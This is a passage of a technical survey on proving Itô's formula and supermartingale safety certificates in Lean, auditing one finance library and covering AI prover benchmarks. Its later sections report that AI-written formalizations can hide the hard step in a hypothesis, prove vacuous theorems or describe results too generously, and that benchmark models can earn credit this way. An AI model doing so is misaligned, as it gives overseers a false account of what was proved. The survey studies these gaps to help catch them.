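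- The remainder in each step is at most C|change|³, where C bounds the third derivative. The sixth moment of the change is 15(T/n)³, so the mean square of the total remainder is at most 15C²T³/n.

For example, if f(x) = cos x, the Itô integral has expectation 0, so the expected value m(t) of cos Bₜ satisfies m(T) = 1 − ½ ∫ m(s) ds. The solution is m(t) = e^(−t/2), which is about 0.61 at t = 1.

The June 2026 theorem requires f to have three bounded derivatives. This covers the cosine but excludes x² and the exponential function, which are among the first examples in most textbooks. Because x² is excluded, Coelho had to prove the formula for ∫ B dB directly. A second version covers functions of time and position, with similar bounds.

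### From bounded derivatives to Itô processes

By November 2026, Coelho's library had a version for every f with two continuous derivatives (a C² function), however fast it grows. The proof stops the path when |B| first reaches N. Until then, only the values of f between −N and N matter, and its derivatives are bounded there. Over any finite time, a continuous path stays between −N and N for some N, so letting N grow gives the result.

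Stopping a process in this way can change whether it is a martingale. In double or nothing, suppose toss n happens at time 1 − 2⁻ⁿ, so all the tosses are over by time 1. The expected fortune is 1 before then, but the fortune is almost surely 0 at time 1, so it is not a martingale. If the game instead stops when the fortune reaches 2ᴺ, the expected fortune stays at 1, and on almost every path this stopping rule has no effect once N is large enough. A *local martingale* is a process that becomes a martingale when stopped at each of a sequence of stopping times that increase to infinity. An Itô integral with an unbounded integrand may be only a local martingale. Safety proofs can often still use it, because a non-negative local martingale with finite initial expectation is a supermartingale.

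The library also covers *Itô processes*, which have the form

Xₜ = x₀ + ∫ bₛ ds + ∫ σₛ dBₛ.

Here b is the drift, σ is the size of the noise, and both must be adapted with continuous paths, though they can be unbounded. For every C² function f, almost surely and at all times t up to T at once,

f(Xₜ) = f(x₀) + ∫ ( f′(Xₛ)bₛ + ½f″(Xₛ)σₛ² ) ds + ∫ f′(Xₛ)σₛ dBₛ.

Suppose X is the difference between a room's temperature and its target, and a thermostat gives it drift −X with noise of size 1. For f(x) = x², the first integrand is 1 − 2X², so the squared error X² tends to fall when it is above ½ and rise when it is below.

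Applying the formula to (X + Y)², X² and Y² gives a product rule for two Itô processes X and Y driven by the same Brownian motion. If their noise sizes are σ and τ, the rule includes the term ∫ στ ds, which does not appear in ordinary calculus.

The library also has a proof of the *martingale representation* theorem, which states that every square-integrable quantity that depends only on the path of B up to T equals its expectation plus an Itô integral with a unique integrand. For example, B_T² = T + ∫ 2B dB. The theorem does not give a formula for the integrand.

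### Lévy's characterisation and Girsanov's theorem

The library also has a proof of Lévy's characterisation of Brownian motion, which Degenne's group had left for later. The Lean theorem requires only that the process be continuous and that both the process and its square minus t be local martingales. The earlier example of customer arrivals shows that the theorem would be false without continuity.

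*Girsanov's theorem* describes how to remove a drift by changing the probabilities of outcomes. Let θ be a bounded predictable process, and give each outcome the weight

exp(−∫ θ dB − ½ ∫ θₛ² ds), with both integrals taken up to T.

The weights have expectation 1, so they define a new probability measure Q. If B has almost surely continuous paths, the process Bₜ + ∫ θₛ ds is a Brownian motion under Q. For example, if θ = 1 and T = 1, the process is Bₜ + t. The probability that it is at least 2 at time 1 is about 0.159 under the original measure and about 0.023 under Q. Similarly, a developer could add a drift to a simulated system to make failures common, then reweight the results to estimate how likely failures are without the drift.

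The boundedness condition excludes many models with feedback. The thermostat's drift, −X, has no upper or lower bound, so the theorem does not cover it. Textbooks usually assume *Novikov's condition* instead, which requires exp(½ ∫ θₛ² ds) to have finite expectation. The library does not derive the theorem under that condition. According to *formal-mathfin* on Reservoir, Q also depends on the chosen end time, so no single measure works for all horizons.

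### Stochastic differential equations

The equation dX = b(X) dt + σ(X) dB is shorthand for

Xₜ = x₀ + ∫ b(Xₛ) ds + ∫ σ(Xₛ) dBₛ.

For the thermostat, b(x) = −x and σ(x) = 1. Itô's formula assumes that X already exists, but here X appears on both sides of the equation, so someone has to prove that a solution exists.

Coelho assumes that b and σ are *Lipschitz*, meaning that b(x) and b(y) differ by at most L_b · |x − y|, and σ(x) and σ(y) by at most L_σ · |x − y|. The *Picard map* substitutes a guess for X into the right side of the equation and returns a new process. A solution is a process that the map leaves unchanged.

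Define the distance between two processes X and Y as the square root of E[∫ (Xₛ − Yₛ)² ds] over the time from 0 to T. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the map multiplies this distance by at most T·L_b through the drift. By the Itô isometry, it multiplies it by at most √T · L_σ through the noise. If

T·L_b + √T · L_σ < 1,

the map is a contraction, so by Banach's theorem it has exactly one fixed point. For the thermostat, L_b = 1 and L_σ = 0, so T must be below 1. If both constants are 1, then T must be below about 0.38.

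On a longer horizon, the map must be applied several times to get a contraction. The standard estimate bounds the squared distance after n applications by (2T(T·L_b² + L_σ²))ⁿ/n! times the original squared distance. For T = 1 and L_b = L_σ = 1, this factor is 4ⁿ/n!, which first falls below 1 at n = 9. Applying the map nine times is therefore a contraction, and its unique fixed point is also the only fixed point of the original map. The library uses this kind of argument to prove that a unique L² solution exists on every horizon.

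However, an L² solution determines the process only up to a set of times and outcomes with measure 0, so changing all its values at one fixed time leaves the solution unchanged. The probability that the process never exceeds a given level is therefore not well defined. The library connects the solution to a process with sample paths only on short time horizons T that satisfy T·L_b + √T · L_σ < 1.

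This gap is small on paper, because putting the L² solution into the right side of the equation once more gives two integrals that have continuous versions for every T. Until someone proves this in Lean, the general existence theorem cannot support a claim about whole paths over a long time. The library also lacks a proof of *pathwise uniqueness*, the property that two solutions with the same starting point and the same noise almost surely agree at all times.

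Explicit solutions avoid part of this problem. The library proves that

Sₜ = S₀ · exp((r − σ²/2)t + σBₜ)

satisfies dS = rS dt + σS dB almost surely at all times at once, where r and σ are constants. This is the standard model of a share price. The library does not prove that S is the same process as the abstract L² solution.

Several other limits matter for models of physical systems:

- *Several dimensions.* The distance between a robot and an obstacle depends on at least two coordinates. The library has the product rule, but its general two-dimensional Itô formula assumes the conclusion.
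- *Jumps.* A component that fails suddenly makes the state jump. The theorems about jump-diffusions, which combine drift, Gaussian noise and random jumps, assume that a suitable process is given. The library constructs one only for the case without jumps.
- *General noise.* Itô's formula covers processes built from one Brownian motion with a fixed starting point. The library has no version for other continuous semimartingales.

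### The semimartingale project

After finishing the construction of Brownian motion in July 2025, Degenne proposed Itô's formula as the next target. The slides *Stochastic integrals in Lean* (2026) describe the goal as a proof in Mathlib for integrals against *semimartingales*. A semimartingale is the sum of a local martingale M and a process A whose paths have finite variation. The paths may jump but must be right-continuous and have left limits. For example, the number of customers who have arrived by time t is a semimartingale, with M equal to that number minus t and A equal to t.

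The integral against A uses ordinary integration on each path. It requires a measure that can take negative values, because A can fall as well as rise. In the project's discussion, Gouëzel objected to defining such integrals by splitting the measure into positive and negative parts, because a theory of vector-valued measures would cover the real, complex and vector cases together. By January 2026, he was working on vector-valued measures.

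For M, the plan follows the construction for Brownian motion but replaces time with a random clock, ⟨M⟩. The *Doob–Meyer theorem* provides this clock. It is a continuous-time counterpart of Doob's decomposition, and it writes M² as a local martingale plus a predictable, increasing process that starts at 0. That process is ⟨M⟩, the *predictable quadratic variation*. For Brownian motion, ⟨B⟩ₜ = t because B² − t is a martingale. The isometry becomes

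E[(∫ X dM)²] = E[∫ Xₛ² d⟨M⟩ₛ].

UCLA takes a similar route for continuous martingales and notes that many of the proofs repeat those for Brownian motion.

The project also needs *right-continuous filtrations*, in which an event belongs to ℱₜ if it belongs to ℱₛ for every s > t. Suppose an alarm should go off at the first moment that is followed, arbitrarily soon, by temperatures above 100 degrees. When the temperature reaches exactly 100, someone who has seen only the path so far cannot tell whether it is about to go higher or turn back. The alarm time is still a stopping time if the filtration is right-continuous. The project's *début theorem* generalizes this to the first time a process enters any Borel set.

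Progress has been uneven. In August 2025, Lorenzo Luccioli said he and two colleagues had an almost complete written plan for the Doob–Meyer theorem. According to the slides, by 30 January 2026 the group had optional sampling for martingales in continuous time and definitions of local martingales, but had "basically not started" the Doob–Meyer theorem in Lean. In a June 2026 copy of the project's plan, *Formalization of a Brownian motion and of stochastic integrals in Lean*, the proof of the isometry for simple processes was still marked "TODO". The version of the repository that Coelho's library used in November still contained some `sorry` placeholders, but the theorems that Coelho's audit checks don't depend on them.

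Coelho obtained usable theorems quickly by restricting the noise to one Brownian motion. The other project would cover jumps and many more kinds of noise, but it has to develop much more theory first.

### Rival developments and outside review

Mathlib did not have Itô's formula when Monticone (2024) asked about it in *Itô's Lemma*. Coelho believes the June 2026 proof of the formula was the first in any proof assistant, based on a search of the Lean, Isabelle and Rocq libraries that month. As of November 2026, no earlier proof seems to have been found, but there appears to be no published independent review of Coelho's results.

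Lean's kernel checks the proofs, so a reviewer would mainly need to examine the definitions and hypotheses. This is a fairly small task for the Itô integral, because its values on simple processes and the isometry determine it. Coelho also proves that the integral satisfies the description of a stochastic integral in Degenne's repository, which checks it against another group's definition.

*A Formally Verified Library of Mathematical Finance in Lean 4* describes two rival Lean developments from 2026. Nagy derives the Black–Scholes equation for option prices from Itô's formula but does not construct the continuous Itô integral. Coelho's library adapts three files from Nagy's work. Ushakov and Berdinsky price options with the Henstock–Kurzweil path integral instead. The benchmark StochBench contains 450 graduate-level Lean problems about stochastic processes. Its developers had no Itô integral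 or similar tools to build on, so they included the properties they needed as hypotheses in 336 of the problems.

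## Can a supermartingale certificate of safety be checked by a proof assistant?

Few stochastic differential equations have explicit solutions, and the exact law of a long discrete process is often as hard to calculate. A supermartingale certificate avoids both problems. It is a function V of the system's state that satisfies an inequality about its expected value one step later. A general theorem then gives a bound on the probability of failure, or a proof that the system reaches a goal, from this inequality.

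A complete check of a certificate involves proving the general theorem, proving the inequality for the specific V and system, and showing that the model matches the program that runs. As of November 2026, Lean and Isabelle have most of what is needed to prove the theorem, but developers usually check the inequality with unverified numerical software. Several proof assistants also have logics for probabilistic programs, which help show that the model matches the code.

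### Ranking supermartingales

Suppose a program's counter starts at 10. At each step it falls by 1 with probability 0.6 and rises by 1 with probability 0.4, and the program stops when the counter reaches 0. The counter falls by 0.2 per step on average, which suggests that the program runs for about 50 steps.

A *ranking supermartingale* makes this argument precise. It is a function V of the state with two properties:

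1. V(x) ≥ 0 at every state x.
2. For some fixed ε > 0, the expected next value of V is at most V(x) − ε at every state outside the goal.

Chakarov and Sankaranarayanan used such functions in 2013 to prove that programs terminate almost surely, according to *A New Proof Rule for Almost-Sure Termination* (2017).

In the soundness proof, T is the number of steps before the system reaches the goal. Stopping the process at time T and adding ε to V for each step taken gives a supermartingale, because V falls by at least ε on average at each step before T. The supermartingale's expectation after n steps is therefore at most V(x₀), where x₀ is the starting state. Since V is never negative, ε · E[min(n, T)] ≤ V(x₀). Letting n tend to infinity gives E[T] ≤ V(x₀)/ε. For the counter, V(x) = x and ε = 0.2, so the bound is 50 steps.

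If the counter rises and falls with equal probability, it still reaches 0 almost surely, but the expected time is infinite, so no ranking supermartingale exists. The rule in *A New Proof Rule for Almost-Sure Termination* covers this case. It allows V to stay level on average, but whenever V equals R, V must have probability at least p(R) of falling by at least d(R). The functions p and d must be positive and non-increasing. For the fair counter, V(x) = x, p = ½ and d = 1 satisfy the rule.

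### A termination rule with a missing condition

In 2015, Ferrer Fioriti and Hermanns proposed a rule for loops that contain other loops. The user first proves that the loop's body terminates, then finds a V that no statement raises on average and that at least one statement in every round lowers by ε. They added a condition to ensure that V is integrable after an inner loop. But *Modular Verification for Almost-Sure Termination of Probabilistic Programs* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2019) showed that the rule is still unsound, because it requires a lower bound on V only when another round begins, so V can become arbitrarily negative in between.

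In their counterexample, x starts at 1 and y at some large number, such as 100. Each round has three steps:

1. Move x up or down by 1 with equal probability, y times, but leave it at 2 if it gets there.
2. Multiply y by 4.
3. Subtract 1 from x, and stop if x is now below 1.

Step 1 does not change the expected value of x, and step 3 lowers it by 1, so V = x satisfies the rule. However, the program stops only if the walk in step 1 avoids 2. A walk of 100 moves avoids 2 with probability about 0.08, and this probability roughly halves each round because y quadruples. These probabilities sum to about 0.16, so the program runs for ever with probability at least 0.84. Walks that avoid 2 in the first round end at about −10.6 on average, which balances those that end at 2. If V had to be non-negative throughout, such large falls would be impossible.

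Huang and colleagues repair the rule with *descent supermartingales*, which must fall by at least ε on average at every statement, and whose changes must all lie between two numbers a and b. Let Vₙ be the value after n statements. By Hoeffding's inequality, for any λ and all large enough n,

P(Vₙ − V₀ ≥ λ) ≤ exp(−2(λ + nε)² / (n(b − a)²)).

These probabilities have a finite sum, so V almost surely eventually stays below the level needed to start another round. V can still become negative, but the counterexample no longer qualifies, because x does not fall on average during the walk.

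### Barrier certificates

For safety, V measures danger. Prajna, Jadbabaie and Pappas developed the method for continuous time in *A Framework for Worst-Case and Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates* (2007). In discrete time, a *barrier certificate* with numbers L > 0 and c ≥ 0 satisfies three conditions:

1. V(x) ≥ 0 at every state.
2. V(x) ≥ L at every failure state.
3. At every safe state, the expected next value of V is at most V(x) + c.

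The conclusion is

P(failure within N steps) ≤ (V(x₀) + cN) / L.

If c = 0, the bound holds for all time. For example, suppose the first counter breaks if it ever reaches 20. The function 1.5ˣ stays level on average, since 0.6/1.5 + 0.4 × 1.5 = 1, so the probability of a break is at most 1.5¹⁰/1.5²⁰, or about 0.017. The program therefore terminates with probability at least 0.98, whatever it does once the counter reaches 20. Chatterjee, Novotný and Žikelić combined such bounds with ranking supermartingales in 2017. They call a region a *stochastic invariant* if the program leaves it with at most a known probability, and they need a ranking supermartingale only inside that region.

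One soundness proof freezes the process at the first failure and adds c to V for each remaining step. This gives a non-negative supermartingale that starts at V(x₀) + cN, so Ville's inequality gives the bound. Another approach, which *On the Construction of Barrier Certificate* (2025) develops, compares the certificate with failure probabilities calculated backwards from the last step. Let pₙ(x) be the probability of failure within n steps from x. The claim is that pₙ(x) ≤ (V(x) + cn)/L. At failure states the right side is at least 1. At safe states, p₀ is 0, and for the induction step

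pₙ₊₁(x) = E[pₙ(next state)] ≤ (E[V(next state)] + cn)/L ≤ (V(x) + c(n + 1))/L.

The induction uses only kernels and integrals, so it requires neither stopping times nor a measure on infinite paths.

### An example with Gaussian noise

Let X be a robot's signed distance from its planned path. At each step a controller halves the distance, and noise adds an independent standard Gaussian variable W, so X′ = X/2 + W. The robot starts at 0 and fails if |X| is ever 10 or more.

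The obvious certificate is V(x) = x². Its expected value after one step from x is x²/4 + 1, which is at most V(x) + 1. Since V is at least 100 at failure states, the probability of failure within N steps is at most N/100. For N = 1,000 this bound is 10, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1.

A function that grows faster does better. Take V(x) = exp(x²/4), which is 1 at the start and at least e²⁵ at failure states. For any number m, a Gaussian integral gives

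E[exp((m + W)²/4)] = √2 · exp(m²/2).

With m = x/2, the right side is √2 · exp(x²/8) = √(2V). Since V ≥ 1, this is at most V + √2 − 1, so V rises by less than 0.415 on average. The table compares the bounds for 1,000 steps.

| V(x) | c | L | Bound |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| x² | 1 | 100 | 10 |
| exp(x²/4) | 0.415 | e²⁵ | 6 × 10⁻⁹ |
| exp(0.35x²) | 2.49 | e³⁵ | 1.6 × 10⁻¹² |

In this simple system, X is Gaussian at every step with variance below 4/3. Adding up the failure probabilities of the 1,000 steps gives a true probability of failure below 5 × 10⁻¹⁵, so even the best certificate in the table is far from exact. But the certificates do not require knowing the distribution of X. They also work for any controller, even a neural network, that moves the robot to a position f(x) with |f(x)| ≤ |x|/2 before the noise acts.

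No certificate with c = 0 could give a useful bound here. From every safe state, the noise causes a failure at the next step with probability at least 10⁻²³, so the robot almost surely fails eventually.

### Checking the theorem and the inequality

Ville's inequality follows in a few lines from the optional stopping theorem, which Mathlib and Isabelle both have. According to the appendix of *A Formalization of Martingales in Isabelle/HOL* (2023), both also have the lemma that a one-step inequality implies the supermartingale property, which is the first step in deriving a probability bound from a certificate. As of November 2026, there appears to be no published proof of the barrier theorem in Lean, Isabelle or Rocq. The backward induction above is probably the shortest way to add one.

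The inequality for the robot is also within reach. Once Lean has a proof of the Gaussian integral, the rest is algebra. With v = √V,

V + √2 − 1 − √(2V) = (v − 1)(v + 1 − √2),

and both factors are non-negative because v ≥ 1. The final number needs a lower bound on e²⁵, and 2.7²⁵, about 6 × 10¹⁰, is good enough to prove that the failure probability is below 7 × 10⁻⁹.

However, condition 3 is dangerous if it uses Mathlib's default value for undefined expectations. Suppose the noise has variance 2 instead of 1. The expected next value of exp(x²/4) is then infinite, but Mathlib's ordinary integral returns 0, so the inequality holds even with c = 0. The failure probability then appears to be at most e⁻²⁵, or about 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹, but the true probability of being at least 10 away at step 1,000 alone is about 9 × 10⁻¹⁰. The barrier theorem is false with this version of condition 3, so nobody could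 prove it in Lean. But a developer who took the theorem from a paper and checked only the inequality in Lean would get no warning. Requiring V to be integrable after each step fixes the problem, as does using Mathlib's integral for non-negative functions, which can equal ∞.

### Certificates from optimizers and neural networks

People rarely find certificates by hand for larger systems. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Abate, Akbarzadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes PRoTECT, a program that searches for polynomial barrier certificates in discrete and continuous time. PRoTECT looks for a V such that V(x) + c minus the expected next value of V is a sum of squares, so that this difference is non-negative everywhere. For the robot and V = x², with c = 1, the difference is ¾x². PRoTECT's developers applied it in 2025 to four of the competition's benchmarks, including models of automated anaesthesia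 and building automation.

PRoTECT uses the numerical solvers Mosek and CVXOPT, whose rounded answers satisfy the required identity only approximately. If someone replaces the rounded numbers with nearby fractions that satisfy the identity exactly, a proof assistant can check it with ordinary algebra, without relying on the solvers. The restriction to polynomials excludes exp(x²/4), but higher powers can partly make up for this. For the robot, x²⁰ rises by at most about 4 × 10¹¹ a step, which gives a bound of about 4 × 10⁻⁶ for 1,000 steps.

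A *neural certificate* uses a neural network as V. Training makes the inequality hold at sampled states, and a separate program must then prove it at all the others. One way is to check a fine grid and bound how fast the two sides can change between grid points. For V = x², the average rise at x is 1 − ¾x², whose slope has absolute value at most 15 between −10 and 10. With grid points 0.01 apart, every state in this interval is within 0.005 of a grid point, so 2,001 checks prove that the rise is at most 1.075 throughout the interval. With four coordinates, a grid of the same spacing has about 1.6 × 10¹³ points. A fully checked proof would also have to account for rounding errors in every evaluation of the network.

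### Properties of infinite runs

Certificates can also cover requirements that no finite part of a run settles, such as returning to a charger infinitely often. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) matches kinds of requirements with the martingale theorems behind their rules:

| Requirement | Example | Theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Reachability | The robot eventually arrives | Supermartingale convergence |
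| Recurrence | It returns to its charger infinitely often | Supermartingale convergence |
| Persistence | From some time on, it stays near its target | Supermartingale convergence |
| Reach-avoid | It arrives without a crash | Convergence and maximal inequalities |
| ω-regular | If requests keep arriving, it keeps answering them | Robbins–Siegmund theorem |

The *ω-regular* properties are those that a finite automaton can recognize by reading an infinite run, and they include all the other examples. The example about requests is a *reactivity* property, which requires one event to happen infinitely often if another does. Lean and Isabelle both have the convergence theorem, and Zhang's Lean work on Q-learning includes a special case of the Robbins–Siegmund theorem.

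A sound rule may have no certificate for some systems that satisfy the property. With a complete rule, a certificate exists whenever the property holds, but it may be too complicated for any current method to find. *Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) claims to give the first sound and complete rules for reactivity, and so for all ω-regular properties. The rules apply to time-homogeneous Markov chains on general state spaces.

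### From the model to the program

The bound for X′ = X/2 + W applies to a real controller only if its code implements that equation. A probabilistic program logic gives the code itself a mathematical meaning. For a program C and a non-negative function f, let wp(C, f)(s) be the expected value of f after C runs from state s. We can calculate it from the program text with simple rules. For example, the rule for running C and then D is wp(C; D, f) = wp(C, wp(D, f)). If V is a barrier certificate for a loop with body C, condition 3 becomes wp(C, V) ≤ V + c at every safe state. If the program includes nondeterministic choices, the inequality must hold for all of them.

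Hurd, McIver and Morgan formalized such a logic in the HOL system in 2005. It covers pGCL, a small language with both random and nondeterministic choices. They also built a tool that turns an annotated program into a list of conditions to prove, and used it on part of Rabin's algorithm for sharing a resource between processes. Others have since extended this work to newer systems:

- *Isabelle.* Cock published a version of pGCL in the Archive of Formal Proofs in 2014. In 2016, Hölzl formalized the expected running time of pGCL programs in two ways, from the program text and from a Markov decision process, and proved that they agree. He also found a flaw in a published proof about a random walk.
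- *Rocq.* In the logic Eris (2024), Aguirre and colleagues treat the permitted probability of error as a budget. A proof may divide the budget unequally among the outcomes of a random choice if the average does not exceed the original amount, which is a supermartingale condition.
- *Lean.* The developers of SampCert (2025) proved that programs for generating noise sample exactly from discrete versions of the Laplace and Gaussian distributions.

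The ranking rule follows almost directly from Hölzl's definition. The expected running time of a loop is the smallest non-negative function that satisfies a one-step equation, so any non-negative function that satisfies the corresponding inequality is an upper bound on it.

Even if the code is correct, the noise may not match the model. Suppose a jolt moves the robot 20 units with probability one in a million at each step. The variance of the noise hardly changes, but the probability that the robot fails within 1,000 steps rises from less than 6 × 10⁻⁹ to about 0.001. The weaker certificate x² uses only the mean and variance of the noise, so its bound remains almost the same.

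### Generators and Dynkin's formula

In continuous time there is no next step, so certificates use the expected rate of change of V instead. For a process dX = b(X) dt + σ(X) dB, the *generator* 𝒜 turns a function f with two continuous derivatives into

𝒜f(x) = b(x)f′(x) + ½σ(x)²f″(x).

*Dynkin's formula* states that, for suitable functions f and stopping times τ,

E[f(X_τ)] = f(x₀) + E[ ∫ 𝒜f(Xₛ) ds ],

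where the integral runs from 0 to τ. In discrete time, the counterpart of 𝒜f(x) is the expected next value of f minus f(x), and the formula follows from Doob's decomposition and optional stopping.

If condition 3 is replaced by 𝒜V ≤ c at every safe state, the probability of failure by time t is at most (V(x₀) + ct)/L. The thermostat described earlier has b(x) = −x and σ(x) = 1. Taking V(x) = exp(x²/2) gives 𝒜V = ½(1 − x²)V, which is never more than ½, so c can be ½. If the room starts at its target temperature, the probability that it is ever 6 degrees or more away in the first 1,000 units of time is at most 501/e¹⁸, or about 8 × 10⁻⁶.

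In June 2026, Coelho proved a special case of Dynkin's formula in Lean. It covers Brownian motion at a fixed time t, and functions with bounded derivatives:

E[f(Bₜ)] = f(0) + ½ ∫ E[f″(Bₛ)] ds.

A safety proof needs Dynkin's formula up to the random time of the first failure. *A Formally Verified Library of Mathematical Finance in Lean 4* (November 2026) describes neither a generator nor this form of the formula, but it does describe most of the results needed to prove the bound. By Itô's formula, V(Xₜ) minus the integral of 𝒜V is a local martingale. If we freeze the process at the first failure and add c for each unit of time remaining, we get a non-negative supermartingale, and a maximal inequality then gives the bound. Someone would still have to combine these steps into a proof, which would cover only one-dimensional systems.

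### A false theorem about certain safety

The risk of skipping a formal proof is greater in continuous time. *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2020) contains a theorem about a function h that is positive inside the safe region and 0 on its boundary. According to the theorem, if a controller keeps 𝒜h ≥ −h wherever h is positive, the system stays safe for ever with probability 1.

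*Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (So, Clark and Fan, 2023) gives a simple counterexample. Let X be a Brownian motion, let the safe region be x ≥ 0, and let h(x) = x. Then 𝒜h = 0, which satisfies the condition, but the path almost surely becomes negative. The original proof used induction over the successive times at which h crosses a level, and assumed that these times tend to infinity. But a Brownian path that reaches a level immediately crosses it infinitely often, so the times are all equal and the induction never advances beyond the first one. The paper also lists five later papers that used the guarantee.

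Their corrected condition is

𝒜h ≥ s²/h − h² · α(h),

where s is the size of the noise in h, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. If the noise does not fade near the boundary, the controller must therefore push the system away with a force that grows at least roughly as fast as 1/h. A force that grows without limit is not always enough. With noise of size 1 and a push of 1/√h, the system can still reach the boundary.

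The correction also contains a small error. For noise of size 1 and a push of γ/h with γ ≥ ½, So and colleagues state that h never reaches 0 and that it almost surely stays above some positive number forever. The second claim is false when γ = ½, because h then behaves like the distance between a two-dimensional Brownian motion and the origin, which never returns to 0 but comes arbitrarily close to it.

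## Does a machine-checked theorem say what its name says?

Lean's kernel would have rejected the faulty proof about stochastic barrier functions, but it cannot detect when a true theorem proves less than its name suggests. Coelho's finance library has some of the best-documented examples, because Coelho publishes an account of what each Lean statement leaves out.

### A theorem that applied to no market

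The Cox–Ross–Rubinstein model approximates a share price over a period T by a random walk with n steps of length T/n. In each step the price is multiplied by u = e^(σ√(T/n)) or d = e^(−σ√(T/n)), while money in the bank grows by a factor of e^(rT/n). The model excludes *arbitrage*, a riskless profit that requires no investment, only if the bank's factor lies strictly between d and u. For a single step with T = 1, r = 0.05 and σ = 0.2, d is 0.82, the bank's factor is 1.05 and u is 1.22, so the condition holds.

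One of the library's theorems states that the price of a call option in this model tends to the Black–Scholes price as n grows. An earlier version assumed that the model excludes arbitrage for every n, including 0, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number. Lean also defines T/0 as 0, so for n = 0 all three factors are 1, and none lies strictly between the other two, as the assumption requires. No market satisfied this assumption, so the theorem was *vacuous*, and one could have proved from the same assumption that the price tends to any other number.

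According to *A Formally Verified Library of Mathematical Finance in Lean 4*, its previous version reported the theorem as checked from end to end. None of the automatic checks found the problem. Someone found it by reading the statement. Coelho restricted the hypothesis to n ≥ 1 and proved that the restricted hypothesis holds whenever |r|√T < σ.

A safety proof could easily contain a similar mistake. Suppose a theorem about a robot assumes that the noise is Gaussian and that it never exceeds 10 units. Gaussian noise exceeds any limit with positive probability, so the assumptions contradict each other, and Lean would accept a proof that the robot never fails.

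### Assumed conclusions and generous descriptions

Even if a theorem's hypotheses are consistent, they can include the hard part of the result. This is the case for the library's theorem on the convergence of Markov chains, where the user has to supply a proof of convergence first. Shum lists other ways in which an AI-written formalization can fall short of a textbook theorem:

- It proves only a special case.
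- It adds a hypothesis that hides the difficult step.
- It replaces an identity with a claim that something exists, such as "the average return time is finite" instead of "the average return time is 1.5 days".
- It proves the main theorem from a helper lemma that assumes what it should prove.

The statement can also be reasonable but its description too strong. Coelho's library once described its version of Girsanov's theorem as producing a Brownian motion. The theorem gave only the joint laws at finitely many times, which do not guarantee continuous paths. Coelho has since proved the stronger result.

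In another case, the library has one function for the probability that a person survives to a given age and another for the probability that a borrower has not yet defaulted. The two are equal by definition because both use the same underlying function, although Coelho had presented their equality as a link between two independently developed definitions.

### The audit of Coelho's library

As of November 2026, the library's benchmark lists 804 results from the literature and gives each one a status:

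| Status | Entries | Meaning |
|---|---:|---|
| Full | 766 | The Lean statement is the claimed result, derived from basic definitions |
| Restatement | 18 | The entry restates a theorem from Mathlib or the Brownian motion repository |
| Reduced core | 20 | The entry proves less than its name suggests |

In eleven of the reduced cores, the conclusion is a field of a structure. Three others depend on a named hypothesis that nobody has proved in Lean, four concern formulas for exotic options, and two prove a special case.

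These gaps matter more for safety proofs than you would expect from the totals, because all eleven results with assumed conclusions concern stochastic processes in general, not finance. They are the five theorems on Markov chains, three on the paths of Brownian motion, the two-dimensional Itô formula, Novikov's condition and the general form of Girsanov's theorem. In mathematical finance, 657 of 666 entries are full, compared with 109 of the other 138.

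Statuses are only labels, so Coelho added automatic checks. The most important is *axiom pinning*. A file records the axioms that Lean should report for 1,111 theorems and definitions, and the build fails if the list includes anything beyond Lean's three standard axioms. This catches a `sorry` in any earlier result they depend on, including results in the Brownian motion repository. It would also catch assumed axioms like those in the linear-bandit proof. Lean's kernel still checks theorems outside the pinned set, and a text search rejects any `sorry` in the library's own files.

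Other checks target weak statements. A full entry must not assume a structure that contains unproved claims, and its proof must not consist only of unfolding definitions. The description of a reduced core must state what the core does not derive. If an entry's statement, imports or Lean version changes, someone has to verify the entry again.

A *satisfiability witness* is a proof that at least one object meets a theorem's hypotheses, which none of these checks establishes. Requiring one would have exposed the error in the option theorem immediately. But the object may be too simple to be informative. For example, a process that never moves satisfies many conditions on noisy systems. A safety proof therefore needs a proof that the model of the actual system meets the hypotheses.

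Coelho combines a witness with a *restatement against Mathlib* for one theorem about coherent risk measures, which are rules for how much capital a portfolio requires. A short file uses only Mathlib's definitions to state the theorem and the claim that such measures exist. Lean's comparator tool then checks that the library proves exactly those statements from the standard axioms. A reader can learn what the theorem means from this file without reading the library's 158,000 lines.

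To extend this to Itô's formula, the file would have to define a stochastic integral or list the properties that determine it, because Mathlib appears not to have one as of November 2026.

The library therefore relies on review to catch vacuous theorems and exaggerated descriptions. After every change to a proof, a multi-agent review compares each affected description with the statement it describes, and a test fails if more than twelve new entries are unreviewed. These reviews have found errors, but they are part of Coelho's own project, so they do not replace an independent reader.

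### StochBench and FormalProofBench

Benchmarks for AI provers face the same problem, because a model can receive credit for proving a badly stated theorem. According to Coelho, 336 of the 450 problems in StochBench (Davidovich et al., September 2026) assume properties that the available libraries could not yet supply.

A problem about the Itô integral, for instance, could introduce an unspecified process I and assume that it satisfies the isometry. A model that solves the problem has shown that it can reason from the isometry, but not that it can construct the integral. Each such problem also needs a witness, an example that satisfies all its assumptions, because they might contradict each other. Coelho's library could now provide witnesses for some of these problems.

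*FormalProofBench* (Ravi, Ying and colleagues, 2026) avoids gaps in Mathlib by choosing problems that users can both state and prove with it. Its 200 problems come from textbooks and qualifying exams, and 34 of them are on probability and stochastic analysis. Experienced Lean users wrote the Lean statements, and at least one other person compared each with the original problem. A model receives the problem in English and in Lean, and has up to 40 turns to search Mathlib, test code and submit a proof. In March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, solved 33.5% of the problems.

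By 29 October 2026, four systems had solved all 100 problems in the private half of a revised version, according to Vals AI's *ProofBench* (2026). They were Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and AlephProver, a specialised system. Vals AI does not publish separate scores for probability, but a perfect total means these systems proved every probability problem in the set. Sonnet 5.5 took about six minutes and cost $0.56 per problem on average.

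The two sets of scores are not directly comparable because of the revision. The benchmark's standard of proof is also slightly weaker than Coelho's, because Vals AI accepts `native_decide`, a tactic that Coelho's library bans. The tactic establishes a fact by running compiled code, so a proof that uses it relies on Lean's compiler as well as the kernel.

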